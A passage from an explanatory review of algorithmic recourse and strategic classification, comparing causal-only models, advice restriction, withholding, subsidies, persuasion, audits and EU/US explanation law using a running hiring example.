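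The subpopulation version fell short of its target in the Covid setting, and the shortfall was larger when the target was lower. With a target of 75%, only 61% of people improved. König and colleagues explain that its averages can include people the model had already accepted, who are more likely to be qualified than the people who receive the advice.

They also checked whether other models fitted to the same kind of data would accept people who had followed the advice, and concluded that such models are unlikely to accept people who had gamed the original model. The results in their tables are more mixed. For programmers, the other models accepted 70% of those who had followed causal recourse and 96% of those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. In the Covid setting, they accepted practically everyone who had gamed and 89% of those who had improved. None of these other models were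 fitted to data from people who had acted on advice, so the test covers only ordinary variation between models.

### Applicants who ignore the advice

Code activity still counts in the full model, so anyone who learns this can ignore the advice and game the model. Suppose an interview is worth 1 to every applicant, a unit of training costs 1 and a unit of code costs a quarter as much. If rejected applicants consider only the recommended training, 29% of all applicants will train, and the remaining rejected applicants, 21% of the total, will give up. If all rejected applicants find out that code counts, nobody will train and 45% of all applicants will post code.

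Methods that rely on advice therefore need an assumption about what people know. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision-maker who chooses a model and a set of recommendations together. Each person learns one recommended change and the prediction it would lead to, then either makes that change, if it is worthwhile, or changes nothing. Vo and colleagues argue that people avoid costly experiments with a model they do not understand. They consider the assumption realistic for insurance and credit pricing, where trying out alternatives is expensive or restricted, and they deliberately leave out anything people know from experience or earlier applications.

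The assumption is least convincing for people who cannot make the recommended change, because they have the most reason to look for another way to get a favorable decision. It is also doubtful in hiring, where applicants already know that employers look at GitHub profiles.

A company could try to keep the weight on code activity secret, but then applicants could not properly challenge its decisions. König and colleagues give the example of someone refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would not reveal this association, but the separate explanations they propose for people who contest a decision would. At the software company, such an explanation would reveal that posting code improves an applicant's chances. The 2021 paper suggests guaranteeing acceptance only for meaningful recommendations, but the full model would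 still accept people who posted code.

Keeping old records would help the company identify some applicants who game the model. If the applicant at X = −1 and Z = −1 comes back with Z = 1 and no more training, a company that assumes their talent and luck are fixed can infer that they gamed the model. It would still estimate their chance of being qualified at 8%. But it has no earlier record of people who post code before they first apply, and it would wrongly suspect a good programmer who had only just made their old work public.

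### Choosing the model and the recourse together

Avasarala and colleagues, whose refitting method also keeps every feature, work out people's responses from a formula. Their model predicts a score w·x, where w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The recommended action a maximises

w·(x + Gₓᵀa) − (1/κ)aᵀCa.

The matrix Gₓ contains the effects of changing each feature on all the features, C contains the costs, and κ is the strength of people's response. The solution is

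a* = (κ/2)C⁻¹Gₓw.

The action raises the target by G_yᵀa*, where G_y lists how changing each feature affects the target. But G_y does not appear in the formula for a*, so the recommended action may be gaming. In the running example, with κ = 2 and equal costs, the full model's weights of ½ and ½ give a recommendation of one unit of training and half a unit of code. If code costs a quarter as much as training, the recommendation is one unit of training and two of code. Maximising the target instead of the prediction would give (κ/2)C⁻¹G_y, which is training alone.

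An appendix to the paper compares improvement-focused recourse to the action that takes the least effort to raise the score by a set amount. But the score is again the predicted one, and the solution combines training and code in the same proportions as before.

Any protection against gaming therefore has to come from the weights, which repeated refitting adjusts to people's responses. In the running example with equal costs, squared error and no penalty on large weights, the model settles at

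Ŷ = 0.42X + 0.47Z.

People now post 6% less code than under the original weights, but they also train 11% less. Code activity has more weight than training, even though the procedure accounts for the fact that posting code does not improve skill.

The formula for a* does not include x, so everyone takes the same action, whatever their starting record. An ordinary regression could handle this uniform shift by changing its constant term, leaving the weights at ½ and ½ and the reward for posting code unchanged. The weights change here only because the paper's model has no constant term to correct its average error. A model in which some people game more than others would be a better test.

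The procedure provably converges when

κ < m/(βΛ), where Λ = ‖C⁻¹‖‖Gₓ‖(‖Gₓ‖ + ‖G_y‖).

Here m measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, β limits how fast its slope can change when the weights or data change, and the double bars denote the size of a matrix. Convergence is therefore harder to guarantee when features are easier to change. With constants estimated from the experiments, the theorem guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, because β is a worst-case figure. On the loan data, refitting failed to converge only at κ = 5, 10 and 15.

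The experiments measure whether the weights settle, how much better the resulting model predicts than one that ignores people's responses, and which features people change. The advantage in prediction grows with κ. The experiments do not measure gaming directly, because they do not compare the rise in people's predicted scores with the rise in their targets, or show what people would have done under the ordinary model.

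The data would also make gaming hard to detect. The loan score is a formula involving loan size, duration, income and savings, and the only other feature people can change, education, affects income. Every possible action therefore affects the target. For the Taiwanese credit card clients, Avasarala and colleagues replaced the records of default with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same six features. A feature that merely predicts default thus becomes a cause of the score, and changing it counts as improvement. (Both scores, as described, also seem to be reversed: the loan score rises with loan size and falls with income, and the Taiwan score is a probability of default. These may be errors in the write-up.) The paper's claim that its method reduces incentives to game therefore has little experimental support.

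### Restricting the model or restricting the advice

| | Causal-only model | Full model with advice only on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before anyone acts | 75% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy if all rejected applicants train | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy if all rejected applicants post code | 75% | 50% |
| Causal knowledge needed to rule out gaming | Which features are causes | The same for effective recourse, but only if people follow the advice |
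| Who can adopt it | Whoever controls the model | Anyone who gives advice |

Restricting the advice gives better results as long as enough people follow it. Suppose a share g of rejected applicants post code and the rest train. The full model's accuracy is then 66.7 − 16.7g percent. If the people who post code would have trained under the causal-only model, the causal-only model is more accurate once g exceeds 1/4. If they would have done nothing, it is more accurate once g exceeds 1/7, though restricting the advice still produces more qualified applicants. Góis and colleagues make a related argument for causal-only models: when a model uses a non-causal feature, people can waste effort on it that they would otherwise have spent on improving.

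To predict the results of its advice, a company has to know how large the causal effects are, which is more than it needs to know to avoid recommending gaming. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If people spend a fraction α of any extra income, the applicant needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more. That is 0.625 if they spend a fifth of the extra income and 2.5 if they spend four fifths. Plečko and colleagues think methods that require a full structural causal model are too demanding for most practical uses.

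The subpopulation version avoids that requirement but still assumes a known causal graph, as do Avasarala and colleagues. Li and colleagues built a deliberately difficult example with 20 equally likely graphs and only one feature that people could change. In that example, only 38 of 100 people had an action that worked under at least 90% of the graphs.

Overlooking a cause does less harm when the company restricts only its advice than when it restricts the model. If it wrongly decides that supervised practice does not improve skill, it will not recommend practice, but applicants who practise anyway can still get an interview because the full model counts practice, which a causal-only model would ignore. Mistaking code activity for a cause leads to gaming under both remedies.

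An employer that controls its model can use either remedy, but König and colleagues note that whoever provides the explanations may not control the model. A careers service, for example, can advise applicants to train, but it cannot make employers ignore code activity. It also cannot promise that employers will compare old and new records, which the individual version may need to guarantee acceptance.

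An employer that has to explain its decisions has a further reason to prefer a causal-only model. König and colleagues observe that if a model can predict accurately from causes alone, the explanation someone needs to contest a decision no longer conflicts with the advice they need to improve.

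## Withholding, limiting and subsidising recourse

A company that adopts either remedy still has to decide whether to give advice. Each recommendation describes a profile the model would accept, usually one close to the threshold, and applicants can share what they learn. Chen and colleagues give the example of GradCafe, a website where graduate school applicants can see one another's records. A rejected applicant who finds an accepted profile there may simply claim to match it.

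### Why a company may say nothing

Chen and colleagues modelled a company that trains the most accurate classifier it can, keeps it secret, and then chooses which rejected applicants to advise. Each profile that the company has accepted or recommended becomes public with probability p. Applicants who receive advice can follow it or falsely claim one of the public profiles, whichever costs less. Those who receive none can only lie. Everyone does nothing if their options cost at least as much as acceptance is worth. The company's payoff is

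true positives − false positives,

so it gains 1 for each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 for each unqualified one.

Accepting someone whose real chance of being qualified is q adds 2q − 1 to this payoff on average. In the model, following the advice raises q to at least 50%, because an accurate classifier accepts only profiles that reach that level, while lying leaves q below 50%. The company wants to accept people who follow the advice and reject those who lie, but it cannot tell them apart.

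This is misreporting, and a causal-only model does not prevent it. Suppose the software company accepts everyone whose training, X, is at least 0. An interview is worth 1 to each applicant, a unit of training costs 1, and lying about training costs a flat 0.3. Applicants can lie only by copying a profile the company has recommended. If the company tells everyone the cutoff, applicants less than 0.3 units below it will train and the rest will lie. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants.

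| | Train | Lie | Qualified and accepted | Unqualified and accepted | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 375 | 125 | 250 |
| Advice | 118 | 382 | 507 | 493 | 14 |
| Advice, with two thirds of training costs subsidised | 316 | 184 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| Advice, if nobody could lie | 341 | 0 | 546 | 296 | 250 |

Advice eliminates almost all of the company's payoff. Even if nobody could lie, the company would gain nothing from giving it, because people who train exactly to the cutoff have a 50% chance of being qualified. The company would accept 171 more qualified people and 171 more unqualified ones, and the two groups would cancel out. It would have more reason to give advice that took people past the cutoff, since someone who trained until they had a 90% chance of being qualified would add 0.8 to the payoff on average.

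Chen and colleagues tested their model on three datasets, predicting whether law students pass the bar exam on the first attempt, whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year, and whether borrowers default. They set p at 0.7 and averaged over 100 runs with randomly chosen costs. As the company advised more people, the share who made real changes fell and the share who lied rose. They concluded that a company acting in its own interest will often withhold advice from most or all people.

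Because the costs are random, this is good evidence that withholding recourse can benefit the company, but weak evidence of how often it does in practice. The model also treats every real change as improvement. If some of the recommended changes were gaming, such as posting code, people who made them would also lower the company's payoff, and it would have even less reason to offer recourse.

### Who loses, and what subsidies do

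Withholding advice does the most harm to people who would have followed it. In the example, the causal-only model rejects 125 applicants who are already qualified, and without advice they don't learn how to reverse the decision. Chen and colleagues measure this loss as the extra effort people need to reach the easiest publicly known profile instead of the one the company could have recommended. They also point out that withholding advice pushes some people towards lying, because it removes an honest option.

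In experiments, they compared white and non-white law students, men and women, and younger and older borrowers. They found gaps in recourse and effort, and concluded that withholding recourse hurts disadvantaged groups most.

As a remedy, they study a subsidy α that cuts the cost of a real change to (1 − α) times its original level and leaves the cost of lying unchanged. A third party such as a government would pay for it, an arrangement they model on an American programme that gives small businesses loans along with financial training. They prove that, for a fixed set of public profiles, a higher subsidy never reduces the share of people who choose recourse. In the experiments, almost everyone chose recourse as the subsidy approached the full cost.

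In the running example, a subsidy of two thirds raises the number of people who become qualified by training from 7 to 50 per 1,000. But the company's payoff is still only 100, compared with 250 if it gives no advice, so such a subsidy may have to come with a requirement to give advice.

Small subsidies can widen the gap between groups, because at first they help only people who could already almost afford the change. The paper does not make clear where the gap starts to narrow. It describes subsidies of 0.4 or less as strong and says they reduce disparities, but it also defines a subsidy of 1 as making recourse free, which would make lower values weaker.

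Its theorem that subsidies shrink the gap in effort is also weaker than it sounds. In the one-feature case that the proof covers, a group's total extra effort is

(1 − α) × n × w × (z − τ),

where n is the number of rejected people in the group, w is the cost per unit of change, τ is the cutoff and z is the lowest accepted profile that is public. The proof uses the same w for both groups, so the gap depends only on how many rejected people each contains. Two groups of equal size would have no gap, even if one of them found recourse much harder in reality.

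### When secrecy backfires

Keeping the rule secret can also hurt the company. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, describe earlier work by Ghalme and others on the "price of opacity". This is the difference between a classifier's error when people have to estimate the rule and its error when they know it. Ghalme and others showed that small mistakes in these estimates can make the classifier much less accurate, and argued that companies therefore have a reason to be fully transparent.

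This can happen in the earlier example where the company expects gaming and raises the full model's threshold from 0 to 0.5, so applicants with predictions between 0 and 0.5 have to post extra code to keep their interviews. If the threshold is secret and everyone believes it is 0.45, those below 0.45 post only enough code to reach it, and the rest do nothing because they think they have already passed. The company rejects both groups, which together make up 16% of applicants. Because 63% of them are qualified, accuracy falls from 83.3% to about 79%.

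This holds only if the company planned for well-informed applicants. If it had left its threshold at 0, keeping the rule secret from applicants would have protected it, as hiding the formula did in Kenya.

### Recommendations as persuasion

Harris and colleagues study an option between disclosing the rule and saying nothing. They use Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone with private information can influence others by committing in advance to a way of revealing it. Before training the model, the company announces how it will choose its recommendations. Applicants start with beliefs about what the model is likely to be, update them when they receive a recommendation, and follow it if they expect that to be worthwhile.

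In their example, a bank wants an applicant to pay off debt. There are three possibilities:

- Paying off the debt would change the decision.
- The bank would refuse the loan anyway.
- The bank would grant the loan anyway.

The bank always recommends repayment in the first case, and in the other two it recommends it with probability q. The applicant gains 2 from acceptance and pays a cost c to clear the debt. If m is the probability that repayment matters, following the recommendation is worthwhile as long as

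q ≤ m(2 − c) / (c(1 − m)).

For example, if m = 30% and c = 1, an applicant who knows nothing about the rule does not repay, because the expected gain of 0.6 is less than c. If the bank discloses the rule, the 30% for whom repayment matters will repay. With persuasion, q can be as high as 3/7, and 60% repay. For half of these people, repaying makes no difference to the decision, but they don't know whether they are in that half.

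The bank never does worse on average than under full disclosure or silence, because it could always choose recommendations that have the same effect as either. Applicants never do worse on average than with no information, but they can do worse than under full disclosure. In this example, disclosure gives them an average gain of 0.3 compared with never repaying, while persuasion at the highest q gives them no gain. Harris and colleagues also simulated the method with data on 9,282 customers who had borrowed against their homes, using four features and a hypothetical action to improve each one. Persuasion did at least as well for the bank as the alternatives in every test, and its advantage grew as customers became less certain about the model.

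The bank assigns its own value to each action, so it can avoid promoting gaming if it knows which actions are gaming. It also has to know each applicant's costs and beliefs. The method assumes that recommendations stay private. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that applicants who compared their recommendations might be able to reconstruct the model, the same risk that led Chen and colleagues' company to say nothing.

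### Releasing a limited set of explanations

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, limit a company to revealing a small set of accepted profiles, one to each rejected person. The company chooses the profile with the best chance of a good outcome among those the person would be willing to reach, which is often not the easiest to reach.

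In the earlier example, with the causal-only model and no lying, the company could ask each applicant within one unit of the cutoff to do a full unit of training. This would raise its payoff from 250 to 385 per 1,000 applicants, while advising them to train only enough to reach the cutoff would leave it at 250. The applicants would spend as much on the training as the interview was worth to them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend such advice by arguing that greater improvement probably makes people better off in the long run.

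Finding the best set of profiles to recommend is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. But repeatedly adding the most useful remaining profile guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. A randomised method that chooses the decision rule and the explanations together guarantees at least 37%. The rule chosen this way turns away some people who would otherwise qualify, if a recommended profile with better odds is within their reach.

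Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on loans from the online lender LendingClub and on credit card data, releasing one explanation for every 20 possible profiles. Both methods worked better for the lender than giving no explanations or giving the ones that took the least effort to follow. On the credit card data, most of the people who responded did not improve unless the lender also changed its decision rule, partly because customers cannot erase a history of late payments. The best set of explanations also included none for customers over 60, until the researchers required some for every age group.

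They also tested what happens when explanations leak. With some probability, each person saw a second explanation chosen at random and followed whichever suited them better. The lender kept most of its advantage even when leaks were common. But the people in this test still made real changes, so the test does not address the concern about false claims.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that each profile's chance of a good outcome stays the same after people respond. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption is likely to fail when the data omit something that affects the outcome. Suppose posting code costs a quarter as much as training and the software company applies the method to its full model. An applicant at X = −1 and Z = −1 would be willing to post four units of code, so the method would recommend doing so. The company would then estimate the applicant's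 chance of being qualified at 92%, when the real chance would still be 8%.

### Explanations that do not mislead

Vo and colleagues ask which explanations leave people no worse off than if they had done nothing. They count a response as harmful if it costs more than the improvement in the prediction is worth. A simplified version of the model can cause harm by exaggerating the benefit of a change. To rule this out for people with any costs, it must satisfy

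improvement shown by the simplified model ≤ improvement in the real model

for every change that really improves the prediction.

In a simulation with 100 people and a curved prediction function, two common kinds of simplified explanation misled many people into a harmful response. A quadratic approximation of the function near each person misled 49% of them, and LIME, a popular method that fits a straight line, misled 95%. Nobody was misled when they were recommended a specific change and told the prediction it would lead to, even when the researchers picked the changes at random. This follows from the researchers' assumption that people accept a recommendation only if it is worth the effort and otherwise do nothing.

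A company can protect people without losing accuracy. On German credit data, Vo and colleagues chose the model and the recommendations together and reached an F-score of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 with ordinary counterfactual explanations. However, only 84% of people followed their recommendations, while everyone followed the counterfactual explanations.

The researchers' definition of harm does not mention the target. Advice to post code counts as harmless if the interview is worth the effort, even though the applicant learns nothing about programming. The German credit results cannot reveal this problem, because the researchers simulated repayment with a model fitted to the same features, so every predictor causes repayment in the simulation.

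### Checking what people report

The approaches so far control what people learn. Estornell and colleagues instead let everyone know the decision rule and use audits to discourage lying. The company announces how likely it is to check each applicant, rejects anyone it catches and fines them. The expected cost of lying is then

probability of an audit × (value of acceptance + fine).

If an interview is worth 1 and the fine is 1, checking 15% of accepted applicants gives a liar an expected loss of 0.3, as in the earlier example. Checking half of them raises the expected loss to 1, the value of the interview, so nobody gains by lying.

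Estornell and colleagues prove that the company should be equally likely to check everyone it would accept, rather than concentrate on suspicious profiles, because liars would claim any accepted profile that it checked less often. When the size of the fine is fixed, the same policy is best for a company maximising its own profit and for one trying to get as many people as possible to choose recourse. They also find that a profit-seeking company may benefit from spending a considerable part of its audit budget on subsidies.

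In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the company check individual features at different rates. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, lie about income at 0.3 or lie about assets at 0.2. Being caught lying costs a further 2. If the lender checks both income and assets 5% of the time, the expected costs of the two lies are 0.4 and 0.3, and the applicant lies about assets. If it checks both 40% of the time, the expected costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Checking income 15% of the time and assets 20% of the time would already raise the expected cost of each lie to 0.6, the same as the credential.

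A lender that uses audits can keep a feature that is informative but easy to lie about, while one without audits might have to drop it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti recommend only as much checking as it takes to deter lying, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. A company that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that someone concerned with everyone's welfare would prefer milder penalties and more checks.

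None of this stops an applicant who has really posted code. The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | What applicants learn | What the company checks | Does it discourage posting code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A recommended action and how the company chooses it | Nothing | Only if the company knows this is gaming |
| Limited explanations | One accepted profile from a small set | Nothing | No, and it may recommend it |
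| Non-harmful recommendations | One change and the resulting prediction | Nothing | No, and it may recommend it |
| Audits | The decision rule, the chance of a check and the penalty | Whether reported features are true | No |

Audits and a causal-only model therefore complement each other. Audits deter false claims about training, and the model removes the reward for code.

### What the law requires

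Whether a company can stay silent also depends on the law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant, fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

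The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be adequate. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the difference does not have to be one that the person can bring about, so the ruling does not require recourse.

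A company cannot avoid this duty just by claiming that its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law cannot settle the question in advance by excluding trade secrets as a rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers harmful decisions based on many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including ones used in hiring and credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. It too requires reasons but not a route to acceptance. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

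The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those for classifying them, until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal did not change Article 86's starting date, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so delaying their classification would make it doubtful whether anyone could rely on the article before the classification rules applied.

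In the United States, lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under the rule's official commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently, or how long they would need to stay. Such a reason is further from recourse than the explanation the EU court described. Federal law places no general duty of this kind on employers.

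A company can therefore withhold recourse under all three sets of rules, but in many cases it must give its reasons, and these may be enough to let applicants game the decision. For example, if a lender names the number of credit cards as a principal reason, the applicant can guess that closing some might help. The duty to give reasons also makes it hard to use recommendations for persuasion, because a recommendation to repay debt is not a reason for the decision if the debt did not affect it.

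### Understanding before recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations should aim first to help people understand a decision, and only then to help them reverse it. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or that it would have done so if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 a year more. Only the second explanation offers recourse, but it hides the main reason for the refusal, which could be grounds for a legal challenge.

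They also object that recourse shifts responsibility onto the person affected. They compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept their walls free of furniture and installed fountains. The tenants could act on this, but the explanation would conceal who was at fault. In the same way, advice to change career to get a loan ignores whatever makes that hard and implies that the bank's rule is reasonable.

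A model may have thousands of counterfactual explanations for one decision. A company could search for explanations that conceal bias, or give different people explanations that contradict each other. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare choosing among explanations to "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. They propose that companies register their method for choosing explanations in advance and then keep to it.

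An obvious objection is that people want advice they can use. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that companies may provide it, but think companies should call it a recommendation and always explain the main reasons as well. They do not offer a method for identifying those reasons, and accept that counterfactual explanations may turn out to be unsuitable for this.

Their argument is a strong objection to keeping the full model and mentioning only causal features. An applicant who is told only about training cannot object that their best code is private. A fuller explanation would let them object, but it would also tell them what to game. The conflict is milder in the bank's case, because nobody can make themselves younger to game the model. Fear of manipulation gives a company no reason to hide features that people cannot change, and these are often the features people would most want to challenge.
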